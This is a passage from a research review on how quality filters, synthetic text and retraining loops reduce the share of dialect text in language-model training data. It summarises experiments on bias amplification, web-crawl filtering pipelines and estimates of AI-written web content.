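The text experiment was less successful. The target was 15% world news, but the researchers knew that GPT-2 wrote much less of it than the theory predicted. To compensate, they set world news at about 44% of the human articles. Although human articles made up 90% of the training data, GPT-2 still wrote about world news only 14% of the time, compared with 12% under the equal mix. Developers who set a dialect quota would therefore have to check what the model writes and adjust the quota.

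The other option is to apply the quota after filtering, by ranking dialect and standard documents separately and accepting the best of each in fixed proportions. Yi and colleagues did this with handwritten digits to keep all ten digits equally common. For a dialect, this method fixes r at 1, so the share stays constant even without new human data.

A quota controls only how many documents carry the dialect label. The filter still selects among the dialect documents, and may keep those with the mildest dialect. Standard documents that a classifier wrongly flags as dialect can also fill the quota, even after the real dialect has disappeared.

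### Adding synthetic dialect

Synthetic dialect would be an easy way to fill a quota. With r = 0.8 and no human inflow, a model trained on 10% dialect produces filtered text with 8.2% dialect. If 980 documents in a new batch come from this text, 80 of them are in dialect. Adding 20 synthetic dialect documents that bypass the filter brings the total to 100 in 1,000. Repeating this for every batch keeps the share at 10% indefinitely.

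Whether adding synthetic dialect text preserves the dialect depends on how closely that text resembles what speakers write. Developers commonly produce it either by asking a language model to write in the dialect or by applying rules that turn standard sentences into dialect ones.

Checks on authenticity are sometimes minimal. In *LLM-to-Speech* (2026), Gemini and Claude wrote reports in Egyptian Arabic as material for a speech system. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts and checked authenticity by inspecting the text by hand, without a numerical measure.

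Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured much more carefully how well synthetic dialect replaces real text. To make the synthetic text, Han collected typical words and endings from a corpus of five Korean regional dialects, turned them into rules and applied these to standard Korean sentences. Han then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 8,600 real examples or up to 26,600 synthetic ones. Recovery is the model's gain from synthetic data as a percentage of its gain from real data.

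| Ability | Before training | Synthetic data | Real data | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 50.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 63.7% |
| Naming the region | 24.7% | 74.6% | 79.4% | 91.2% |
| Writing in the dialect | 45.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 72.4% |

The translation and writing scores measure how many short letter sequences the output shares with a human version. The synthetic data did worse on a stricter measure, how often the model's translation into standard Korean exactly matched the human one. Training on synthetic data raised that rate from 2.2% to 11.6%, while training on real data instead raised it to 24.7%.

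Recovery looked much better when measured by counting dialect words. It was 92.3% in writing and 119.3% for using words from the correct region, and the second figure would mean that synthetic data was better than real data. But Han found that the rules could produce every word on the scoring list, so the score partly measured whether the model had learned the rules.

To test this, Han withheld a fifth of the dialect forms from the rules and scored the model only on those. Recovery fell from 91.8% to 8.1%. The model had learned very few of the forms missing from its synthetic data. It had not become worse at the dialect in general, since the three scores in the table did not fall.

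In a retraining loop, a word or construction that the rules leave out gets no support from the added text, so it continues to decline even while the dialect's measured share stays constant. Han's experiment covers a single round of fine-tuning and includes no human ratings, so it does not show how quickly this would happen.

Defenders of synthetic dialect can point to better methods. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists to check the rules for nine national varieties of English and to correct the instructions and examples given to the models. The models needed this help because they tended to fall back on standard grammar even when told otherwise. An earlier method also made obvious mistakes, such as putting the archaic "thou" into Irish English. Human raters found the new text more natural than text from earlier synthetic methods in 98.8% of comparisons,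 but these comparisons did not include human writing.

Training on this synthetic text also raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at identifying the variety of human-written passages from 38.9% to 58.3%. This is evidence that the synthetic text contains genuine cues, although recognising a variety is easier than writing it well, as Han's results also suggest.

The linguists also judged that a model's replies should leave out up to 90% of the grammatical features in a standard reference database, depending on the variety. They regarded many features as natural for users but inappropriate or exaggerated in a chatbot. Oh and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for the user and the chatbot. If a developer saved only the chatbot's replies for later training, most of those features would be missing. The model would need the users' messages in its training data to keep learning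 them.

Synthetic dialect may not need to be authentic to help models understand real dialect. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) altered the sounds, endings and common words of text in widely used languages to mimic how related languages typically differ, then trained translation models on the result. On poorly translated varieties from six language families, one model gained an average of 4.1 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Random alterations raised its score by only 0.4. The gain was 11.5 points for Romance varieties but only 1.0 for Arabic ones.

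*Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) makes a similar case for speech. A language model rewrites standard sentences in dialect, and a standard voice reads them aloud. The result typically sounds non-native, but the paper argues that the dialect's words and grammar still provide useful training. Both methods could help a model understand speakers even if it writes the dialect poorly. They also make it more important to keep such text out of the data that later models learn to write the dialect from.

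Zaghouani recommends this kind of separation for dialect collections. Human text remains the main source, while synthetic text is labeled, kept in its own section, and reviewed by native speakers before release. Zaghouani also suggests limiting synthetic text to 20% of large collections and regularly checking the frequency of dialect markers. These guidelines are based on principles rather than experiments, but the floor formula gives a rough estimate of the limit's effect in a training loop. If at least 80% of every batch were unfiltered human text, a 10% dialect would stay at about 9.6% at r = 0.8, and about 9.2% even at r = 0.62.

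## Experiments on minority groups and rare content in retraining loops

No published experiment seems to have tracked a dialect's share, or the frequency of its features, over several rounds under both replacement and accumulation, so the calculated floors and rates of decline have not been tested for dialects. The nearest experiments tracked gender labels, political leanings, stereotypes or rare images. Two of them compared replacement with accumulation on text, but neither comparison included a biased filter. Qiao and colleagues tested both regimes with and without a filter, but on clusters of points rather than text.

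### Human labels in a growing pool

In the earliest of these experiments, *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) kept all the old data and in every round added m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. They then trained a new model on the whole pool, so this was accumulation with a human inflow of h = m/(m + k).

They proved that such a loop stays stable if each model roughly reproduces the mix in its training data. Suppose every model misses that mix by δ, always in the same direction, and let g be the gap between the pool's mix and the human one. The human part of a new batch has no gap, and the model's part has a gap of g + δ. The pool settles when

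g = (1 − h)(g + δ), which gives g = (1 − h)·δ/h.

The model's output differs from the pool's mix by another δ, so its total gap is δ/h. With h = 20%, an error of one percentage point can grow to at most five points.

The bound also covers a biased filter if we count the filter's effect as part of the model's error. With r = 0.8, the first round of filtering lowers a dialect's share from 10% to 8.16%, a loss of 1.84 points. At h = 20%, the bound then allows a loss of up to 9.2 points, nearly the dialect's whole share. The floor calculation gives a loss of 5.4 points in the filtered text, so the bound is correct here but too loose to be very reassuring.

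In practice, the bias grew little where the first model's error was small. In one image set where half the images showed dogs, the share that the model labeled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points after 90 rounds in which it supplied 80% of the new labels. The rise was larger when each model trained on a random 50,000 images from the pool, which eventually held 500,000. Taori and Hashimoto had expected this, because a model's error usually shrinks as its training set grows. Subsampled accumulation could therefore be worse for a dialect than full accumulation, even though the two give the same average share when models copy their training mix perfectly.

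The first model's error was much larger on imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities such as cooking. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were "female" and 30% were "male", the first model chose "male" 10% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share had fallen to 3% with a human inflow of 20%, and to 5% with an inflow of 50%.

We can use these numbers to roughly check the recursion for dialect shares. A drop from 30% to 10% multiplies the odds of a male label by 0.26. If every later model had changed the odds in its own training mix by the same factor, the male share after 16 rounds would have been about 4% at the lower inflow and 6% at the higher one. The actual decline was slightly faster.

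The same check fails on text. GPT-2 completed sentences from the web for 13 rounds, with a human inflow of 20%. A classifier rated 23% of the human completions as toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's. With a constant bias of that size, the toxic share would have fallen to about 10%. Instead, it stayed at 14.5% with nucleus (top-p) sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. Taori and Hashimoto suggest that later models had more data and so reproduced the human mix better, which offset part of the drift. More data would not correct a filter's bias.

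Beam search also made the text more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetition here, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound. With nucleus sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. So the loop was most stable when the models' outputs resembled random samples from their training data.

Other early work also found losses. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) reported that classifiers trained on synthetic data increasingly favour certain labels over successive generations. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) trained language models on logic expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The output remained correct but became less diverse, and fresh data slowed the decline without stopping it. This result does not rule out that diversity would eventually level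 off, because such a decline would look the same in its early rounds.

### Political leaning with and without the old data

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared replacement and accumulation directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then predicted the 64 tokens following each 64-token block of a human article, and these predictions became the new training set. Over ten rounds, a classifier sorted each model's articles by political leaning. They did not filter out any of these articles.

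Under replacement, the share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% in the first model's output to 67.6% by the sixth round, then stabilised. Centrist articles stayed at roughly 35%, so left-leaning articles, a third of the human data, must have almost disappeared at the peak. Under accumulation, the right-leaning share was 42.7% after ten rounds. Putting a random 10% of the human articles back into each round's training data worked equally well, with a right-leaning share of 41.9%.

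Under accumulation, the final model was closer to the human mix than the first one, so accumulation did more than slow the bias. Going from 33.3% to 53.7% multiplies the odds of a right-leaning article by 2.3. If every model had repeated that increase, the share would have reached about 85% under accumulation. Extra training is one likely reason the bias shrank instead. By the last round the pool was eleven times its original size, so the model trained for eleven times as many steps and presumably fitted the balanced human articles better. The human text in every prompt may also have limited the drift in both regimes.

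One of their examples resembles the replacement of a dialect word. An original article used "undocumented immigrants", but the synthetic versions used "illegal immigrants" from the first model onwards. In the runs without human data, perplexity kept falling even as the articles became incoherent.

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that bias can keep growing even when collapse does not occur. Their second experiment started from 1,518 centrist articles and put 10% of them back in each round; it did not test accumulation. Text quality held up, while centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. But all the human articles were centrist, so the retained ones would pull the output towards 100% centrist, and I would not count the rise as a failure of human data to protect the human mix. The published version of *Bias Amplification* (2025) supports the conclusion better, with simulations in which bias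 intensifies without any sampling error. This fits the distinction between selection and drift.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, used larger models and a second source of bias. They assumed that users whom a model serves badly send it fewer prompts, so they cut the disadvantaged group's share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds of the news task. Because they imposed this decline, the experiment cannot show how fast a group's share would fall by itself. They measured the fraction of right-leaning continuations on a balanced set of 1,000 test articles.

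With Llama 3.1 8B, this fraction rose from 55.9% to 71.4% when each model continued training from the previous one on new synthetic text only. It rose to 59.8% when human text replaced the synthetic text and the shift between groups stayed the same. The imposed shift seems to have contributed little. In Llama 2 7B, the fraction rose from 58% to 74.0% with a falling group share and to 74.6% with a constant one.

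Accumulation had mixed effects. In the news task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it slowed the growth of the bias but did not reduce it below the starting level or match the results with human data. In a task on the model's preference for factual over creative writing, it came close to the human-data results. For Llama 2 7B, accumulation did not reduce the bias at all when each model continued from the previous one's parameters. The bias can then persist in the parameters as well as in the text, so adding old text to the training set removes only one of the ways it passes from model to model.

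They also tried generating several continuations per prompt, scoring them for fluency and for similarity to the human continuation, and keeping more from the disadvantaged group. This selection reduced the bias more than accumulation did on news, but slightly less on the writing task. In preliminary runs, they instead trained models to prefer the more fluent of two continuations. The fluency score did not measure politics, and the right-leaning fraction, which started at 63.1%, ended between 61.3% and 64.6%. A quality score can therefore be nearly neutral between two groups, but fluency scores are much less likely to be neutral between a dialect and the standard variety.

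### Stereotypes and typical examples

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether synthetic text strengthens stereotypes about occupations. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions, and then on five rounds of synthetic biographies. In one regime, each model continued from the last one's parameters, and in the other, training restarted from the original model. Both regimes were forms of replacement because each round discarded the previous synthetic text.

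The main measure was based on how much more accurately a model identified the professions of one gender than of the other. When each model continued from the last, this gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The synthetic biographies in that run began with the first 30 tokens of human ones, so people had written nearly half of the text. In a second run, the model was given three human-written examples and generated whole biographies. The gap score rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5. By then the model scored 24.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, so the smaller gap may simply reflect a much weaker model.

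The restarted runs give better evidence that bias can grow before general ability falls. After one round, the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 while the MMLU score stayed at 42. But the gap also moved by three or four points between some later rounds, so small changes are hard to interpret. The experiment did not track how many of the biographies were about women, so it provides evidence about associations but not about women's share of the biographies.

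A category can also keep its share while its content changes. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained small image generators for six rounds on pictures of T-shirts and bags. Each round replaced the previous training set with 128 images, some of them new human data and the rest from the previous model. They used no filter, but in some runs they added noise to the codes from which the model made its images.

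In the clearest case, bags were 20% of the human data and the inflow was 56%. After six rounds with noise, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. But typical bags, those that looked at least as bag-like as the median real one, had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without noise. The classifier's total did not show this loss because it included distorted T-shirts mistaken for bags.

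The noise acted much like a harsh filter on typical bags, reducing them on average from 6.5% to 2.8% of the returned images (r = 0.41). At an inflow of 56%, the floor formula puts their share of the training data at about 69% of the human level. Their share of the models' output was lower, at 57% of the human level, probably because the generators also underproduced typical bags relative to their training data. The match is reasonable for such a simple formula, and the result agrees with the prediction that a steady human inflow keeps a minority above zero.

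Zhang and colleagues also tested a 5% minority among points in a plane, with 40 human examples in each set of 128. When every synthetic point received a little noise, the typical part of the minority had lost more than half of its share after six rounds in 26% of runs. This rose to 52% when only a quarter of the synthetic points received noise, at twice the size, which gives the same average variance. Chance matters a great deal with so few examples, so these risks would not carry over to a large text corpus.

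### How the results fit the predicted decline

| Experiment | Model and data | Rounds | Data regime | Filter | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and Hashimoto, images | ResNet-18, imSitu | 16 | Accumulation, h = 20% or 50% | None | "Female" labels where people chose about 70% | 90% → 97% or 95% |
| Taori and Hashimoto, text | GPT-2, web sentences | 13 | Accumulation, h = 20% | None | Toxic completions | 14.5% → 14.5% (nucleus) or 11.5% (beam) |
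| Wang, Wu and colleagues | GPT-2, news | 10 | Both | None | Right-leaning articles | 53.7% → peak of 67.6% (replacement) or 42.7% (accumulation) |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama models, news | 3 | Both | None in this comparison | Right-leaning continuations | 55.9% → 71.4% (replacement, Llama 3.1); slower rise with accumulation (Qwen2.5) |
| Proskurina and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, biographies | 5 | Replacement | None | Gender gap in naming professions | 13.2 → 19.4 or 13.5 |
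| Zhang and colleagues | Image generator, T-shirts and bags | 6 | Replacement, h = 56% | None, but noise in some runs | Typical bags, relative to human data | 82%, or 57% with noise |

The gender labels and the Qwen2.5 news results fit the predicted pattern best, because the bias kept growing even though the old data stayed in the pool. The GPT-2 news results do not fit it, because accumulation brought the output closer to the human mix. The toxic completions partly fit the pattern.

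Most of these results concern errors that the models introduced. More data or more training can reduce such errors, and accumulation provides both. The prediction of a slow decline applies to a bias that does not shrink, so the favourable results do not refute it. But they suggest that, without a filter, accumulation may protect a minority better than a constant-bias calculation implies.

The short runs are another reason for caution. With r = 0.8 and accumulation, a 10% share would still be 8.1% after three rounds. An experiment with three rounds and a few thousand documents could easily miss a decline that small.

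### Using groups and opinions as stand-ins for dialects

Political leaning is an imperfect substitute for dialect because writers can express either leaning in standard English. There is also no obvious reason why a quality filter would favor one leaning, whereas most of the filters that researchers have tested favor the standard variety. The minorities in these experiments were also much larger. Left-leaning articles were a third of the human news data, but African American English makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in large open corpora.

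In the news experiments, every synthetic passage continued a human one, so the prompts fixed the topics and strongly influenced the leaning. If half the prompts were in dialect, a model would presumably keep writing a lot of dialect even if it rarely did so without them. It may also copy dialect from a prompt more reliably than it copies an opinion, because dialect shows in almost every sentence. Results from a loop with such prompts could therefore overstate how well accumulation protects a dialect in freely generated text.

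Fine-tuning also differs from training from scratch because it starts with a model that may already be biased. Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of the articles GPT-2 wrote were right-leaning and only about 5% were left-leaning, so some of the later bias may reflect its original training instead of the loop. Similarly, a model already strongly biased toward standard English would add to any filter's effect against a dialect.

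Topics, like opinions, are an imperfect measure of dialect. When Wei and colleagues had simulated users favour sports articles, GPT-2 wrote almost nothing else, but a sports article and a world-news article can share the same grammar. Liu tracked grammatical features, which are more relevant to dialect erosion, but only under pure self-training.

Although the bag images contain no language, they may be the most useful analogy, because a dialect label could hide the loss of characteristic constructions in the same way.

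### The missing experiment

A direct test would need a corpus with a known dialect share. For example, researchers could collect 10,000 human documents in a dialect and 90,000 in the standard variety, matched for topic, genre and length. They would train a small language model from scratch on this corpus to avoid the biases of an existing model. Each model in the loop would then generate new documents without human prompts, since prompts could determine which variety it used.

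After the first model, the loop would split into replacement and accumulation, each with the filter off or with r set to 0.95, 0.8 or 0.62. To control r exactly, the researchers could use a dialect classifier and discard documents at random, at a different rate for each variety. Each model would generate enough text for 100,000 documents to pass, so that a stricter filter did not also mean a smaller batch. If models reproduce their training mix, the dialect's share of the training data after ten rounds should be:

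| Filter | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 10% | 10% |
| r = 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| r = 0.8 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| r = 0.62 | 0.1% | 4.6% |

The runs with the filter off would show how far models depart from this assumption on their own. If the share also fell in those runs, researchers could estimate the models' own bias and include it in the predictions for the filtered runs. If the share levelled off early under accumulation while r was still 0.8, that would count against the recursion.

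If the researchers measured the share in a random sample of 10,000 documents from each model, chance alone would move a 10% share by about 0.3 percentage points. A single run would therefore be enough to detect the effect of r = 0.8, but detecting the effect of the mild filter under accumulation would take repeated runs. Five repeats of all eight conditions for ten rounds would mean training 400 small models. Training runs should also be equally long in both regimes, because otherwise accumulation would get more training steps as well as more data, as it did in the GPT-2 news experiment. Each accumulation run could train on a fixed-size sample of the pool, with a few full-pool runs to check whether sampling affects the results.

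The classifier used for filtering should not be the only measure of the results. Researchers would also need to count individual dialect features, measure loss on human text in both varieties, and ask native speakers to rate a sample without knowing which model or person wrote it. Matched questions in both varieties would test comprehension.

Two additions would bring the experiment closer to practice. The first is to replace the random rejection with a real quality filter at its usual cutoff and remeasure r every round, separately for human and synthetic text. The second is to have people write 20% of each new batch. At r = 0.8, the dialect's share after ten rounds should then be 5.7% under replacement and 7.8% under accumulation, and both runs should eventually approach the same floor.

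## What training pipelines keep, discard and rewrite

No experiment has compared developers who keep all their old text with developers who discard it. Developers mostly keep it, but they train only on the part their filters select, and language models increasingly rewrite that part. Human dialect can therefore disappear from the training data even if developers delete no documents.

### From raw crawls to a training set

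Much of the text in large training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied large parts of the public web at regular intervals since 2008. For example, the first version of Nvidia's open corpus Nemotron-CC combines 99 of these crawls, according to *daVinci-LLM* (2026). Nvidia extracted the text, kept the English pages, removed duplicates across all the crawls and scored each document with several classifiers for educational value and informativeness. It then used the scores to sort the documents into five quality tiers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic text that a model produced by rephrasing existing text.

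A smaller German pipeline shows how much each step can remove. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, counts the documents left after each step for one Common Crawl snapshot:

| Step | Documents left | Kept from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 2,301 million | |
| Language filter | 19.2 million | 0.8% |
| Line filter | 16.0 million | 83% |
| Document filter | 3.73 million | 23% |
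| Web address filter | 3.68 million | 99% |
| Profanity filter | 3.65 million | 99% |
| Deduplication | 1.87 million | 51% |

About one in ten of the documents that passed the language filter remained after the last step in the table. A language-model-based filter then scored the remaining text. A minimum score of 1 kept 48% of the words, 2 kept 17%, and 3 kept only 4%.

The profanity filter removed less than 1% of documents, but those could include every document in a dialect that makes up 0.1% of the corpus.

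Deduplication often removes more text than any quality filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that removing exact copies cut 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports a drop from 786 million documents to 111 million in an archive of German academic websites, probably in large part because crawlers kept returning to unchanged pages. The amount of distinct text therefore grows much more slowly than the number of stored pages, and the pool-size rule depends on the growth in distinct text.

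Removing copies might help a dialect. If standard documents have three copies on average and dialect documents two, deduplication acts like a filter with r = 1.5. But developers may add some of the repetition back. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, filters and deduplicates them, then deliberately repeats those that score well for quality. The final dialect share then depends on the quality scores again.

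### Documents that stay in storage

A training run uses a limited number of tokens, so developers decide how many times a model trains on each part of the corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the model's developers based this decision on Nemotron-CC's tiers. They repeated the highest-quality and synthetic tiers several times but did not train on the large medium-quality pools, which are still on their list of datasets.

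In the example corpus of 1,000 documents, suppose the top tier holds 300 documents, 15 of them in dialect, and the medium tier holds the other 700, 85 of them in dialect. If a developer trains on the top tier three times and skips the medium tier, 5% of the training data is in dialect, compared with 10% of the stored text. A filter with r = 0.47 would reduce the share by the same amount. The random sample used in subsampled accumulation would have kept it at 10% on average.

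If the token budget stays fixed, the number of dialect documents a model sees falls in proportion to their share of the data. But budgets have grown quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. With ten times the budget, a model sees as many dialect documents as before even if their share has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite an estimate of about a quadrillion tokens for all available text, so budgets can keep growing, though most of that text would probably fail filters as strict as the German ones.

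### New filters on old crawls

Nvidia's classifiers scored text from all 99 crawls, including pages people wrote long before the classifiers existed. A developer who builds a new corpus this way applies the newest filter to the whole archive.

This is less harmful than the repeated filtering that removed most human documents in the earlier example. If the developer starts from the raw crawls each time, every human document goes through only the current filter, so the bias does not compound. With r = 0.8, dialect makes up 8.2% of the filtered human text in both the first corpus and the tenth. A harsher filter with r = 0.6 would lower that to 6.3%, and a fair one would bring it back to 10%. Keeping the raw crawls therefore lets a better filter recover documents that a worse one rejected, a benefit that the share calculations do not capture.

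Many developers start from someone else's filtered corpus instead. *daVinci-LLM* used the non-synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, and *RePro* (2025) applied a quality classifier to web text that had already passed rule-based filters. The relative pass rates multiply with each filter, and a rejected document returns only if someone goes back to the original crawl.

### Rewriting web text

To get more high-quality text from a limited supply, developers also have language models rewrite web pages. At first, Nvidia rewrote only the highest-quality tier. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a much larger effort, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model used five prompts to rewrite medium-high-quality text from 110 crawls from 2013 to 2025. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia also translated recent pages into English from nine languages, including German, Italian and Japanese. If a page was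 in a regional dialect, its translation would keep the content but lose the dialect.

Rewriting can affect a dialect more than rejection does. In the example, a filter with r = 0.8 rejects 36 of the 100 dialect documents and 180 of the 900 standard ones, which leaves a dialect share of 8.2%. If a model then rewrites all 216 rejected documents into standard prose and the developer adds them back, the corpus again has 1,000 documents, but only 64 (6.4%) are in dialect. The filter and the rewriting together have the same effect as C4's word list, whose r is about 0.62.

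The outcome depends on how many of the 36 rewritten dialect documents stay in dialect. If half do, the dialect share is again 8.2%, and rewriting has done no further damage. If more than half do, the share rises. *RePro* mixed original and rewritten text in equal amounts, so the rewritten half of a corpus can matter as much as the original half.

No one seems to have measured how much dialect survives in a rewritten pretraining corpus. The closest measurements come from writing assistance. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, gave five open models 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, 951 of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. They looked for 108 words and constructions typical of these varieties. When they asked for more professional and grammatical text, the models removed a little over half of the markers:

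| Type of marker | Example | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Kindly", "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 53.1% |

The paper also reports an average loss of only about 10% per text. That average seems to include many texts in which the researchers had found no markers, but the paper does not reconcile the two figures. I would treat the marker counts as a sign that rewriting can remove many markers, not as an estimate of the loss in a training corpus.

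Even if each dialect marker independently has a 53% chance of disappearing, a text with three markers has only a 15% chance of losing them all, so a classifier might still label many such texts as dialect.

Prompts can reduce the loss. When Navneet and colleagues asked the models to preserve regional expressions, average erasure fell by 29%. In a test on 200 texts, forcing the models to copy the marked words reduced it by 47%. But a word can remain in the text and still lose its function, as when "kindly" stays in a sentence whose tone no longer expresses respect for a superior. Some of Nvidia's prompts for pretraining data turn web pages into questions and answers, which may preserve even less of the original wording than a request for a more professional email.

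### How much new web text people write

The amount of new human text entering training data depends on how much of the web people still write. Estimates of that share differ widely, partly because some cover everything online and others only new pages.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made the broadest estimate of AI text on the web. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and ran two AI detectors, one only on English and bilingual pages. Crawls from before 2022 contain hardly any AI text, so they treated detections there as false alarms and used them to correct the later figures. The correction matters a great deal because the main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones in those early crawls.

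*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) used the same main detector on 490,000 English pages but did not correct for its errors. Two other studies looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English websites from the Internet Archive by the date of their first capture. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a marketing firm that advises companies on search rankings, averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 English articles and counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text was.

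| Source | What it covers | Date | AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
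| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The estimates differ most for existing English pages, at 33% and 10%. Missed AI text explains only part of this gap. The detector both groups used caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English texts in benchmark tests, and correcting Pew's 10% for that and for a 1% false-alarm rate would raise it only to about 13%. The two groups also set different detection thresholds, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap these choices explain.

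The figures for new pages agree better, but they are also incomplete. The Pew Research Center found publication dates on only 10% to 15% of pages, and its 35% figure applies only to those. Articles may also be more heavily AI-written than other pages, which would explain Graphite's higher figure.

Estimates of the trend also differ. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of the whole web rose by 8.1 percentage points a year over roughly the same period, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. A steady 50% share of new articles would still raise the AI share of the whole web as articles accumulate, but would not by itself make it rise faster. AI text may be spreading to other kinds of pages, such as those of small businesses.

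The growth rate also implies that AI had written about 11% of the web by January 2025. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate of 30% for 2025, which is therefore probably too high for the web as a whole, though reasonable for new pages.

If AI writes 35% to 50% of new English text, human inflow is 50% to 65% before developers add their own synthetic text. With r = 0.8 and unfiltered human text, the floor for a 10% dialect would be between 8.4% and 9.1%. A developer who adds as much synthetic text as new web text halves the human inflow, which lowers the floor to between 6.4% and 7.2%.

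These averages may not apply to dialect writing. Visokay and colleagues excluded short pages, and Common Crawl misses many social media platforms, where people probably write more dialect than on company websites. Human dialect could therefore be more common online than the estimates suggest, but a pipeline built on Common Crawl would not collect much of it.

Text that Common Crawl collected before 2022 is almost certainly human-written. A developer who wants to give human text extra weight can therefore identify it by date, without a detector.

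### Whether people write less dialect with AI tools

The floor also depends on how much dialect new human text contains. If people let a model edit their writing, what they publish may have less dialect even when the ideas and most of the words are theirs.

Experiments consistently find that models standardise text when they revise it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote 300 personal narratives under three prompts. All three changed 13 measures of style in the same direction; for example, they used fewer contractions and wrote less in the first person. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that model-polished texts vary less in complexity than the originals, whichever prompt the researchers used. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes the same tendency with text in African American English.

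There is less evidence about what people publish. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify academic authors' native language from their abstracts. Signs of a native language were weaker in abstracts published after language models became common, and they also weakened when the researchers had models rewrite abstracts from any period. The rewriting test makes AI editing a plausible cause of the decline, but it does not rule out others, such as a change in who publishes.

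*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions moved Indian writers towards Western styles. The experiment is more relevant to the question because people were writing their own text and could reject the suggestions.

Dolezal and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They found no statistically significant link between the amount of AI text in a given month and how alike writing styles on new websites were. The correlation of 0.24 was in the direction a loss of variety would predict, but with only 33 months of data it could easily be chance. Their measure of style was general, so it might have missed a decline in a few dialect constructions. The *content* of AI-written sites was less varied, with an average similarity 33% higher than among other sites.

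Some dialect speakers may avoid AI writing tools. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which African American users felt alienated by these tools, both when the tools failed to recognise their dialect and when they tried to imitate it. People who stop using the tools would continue to publish unedited dialect. Estimating the future share of dialect would require measuring how much dialect the same people write with and without AI help over several years, and none of this work does that.

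### The dispute over realistic conditions

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions of model collapse depend on conditions that real training does not meet. They list five trends that they consider realistic:

- developers use more computing power for each generation of models;
- they train on more data;
- the data gets better, because filters and the models that write synthetic text both improve;
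- synthetic text accumulates alongside human text;
- the human fraction of all text falls, though perhaps not to zero.

Some researchers give little weight to experiments that replace human data with model output, because developers don't delete existing web text after training a model. They also note that leading developers already hold large collections of text from before AI writing was common. They therefore expect average error to stay under control.

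The pipelines described above support most of this list, but the third trend, stricter quality filtering, can remove more dialect. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that subgroups often bear more of the harm when rare content disappears, so they do not promise that dialects will be safe.

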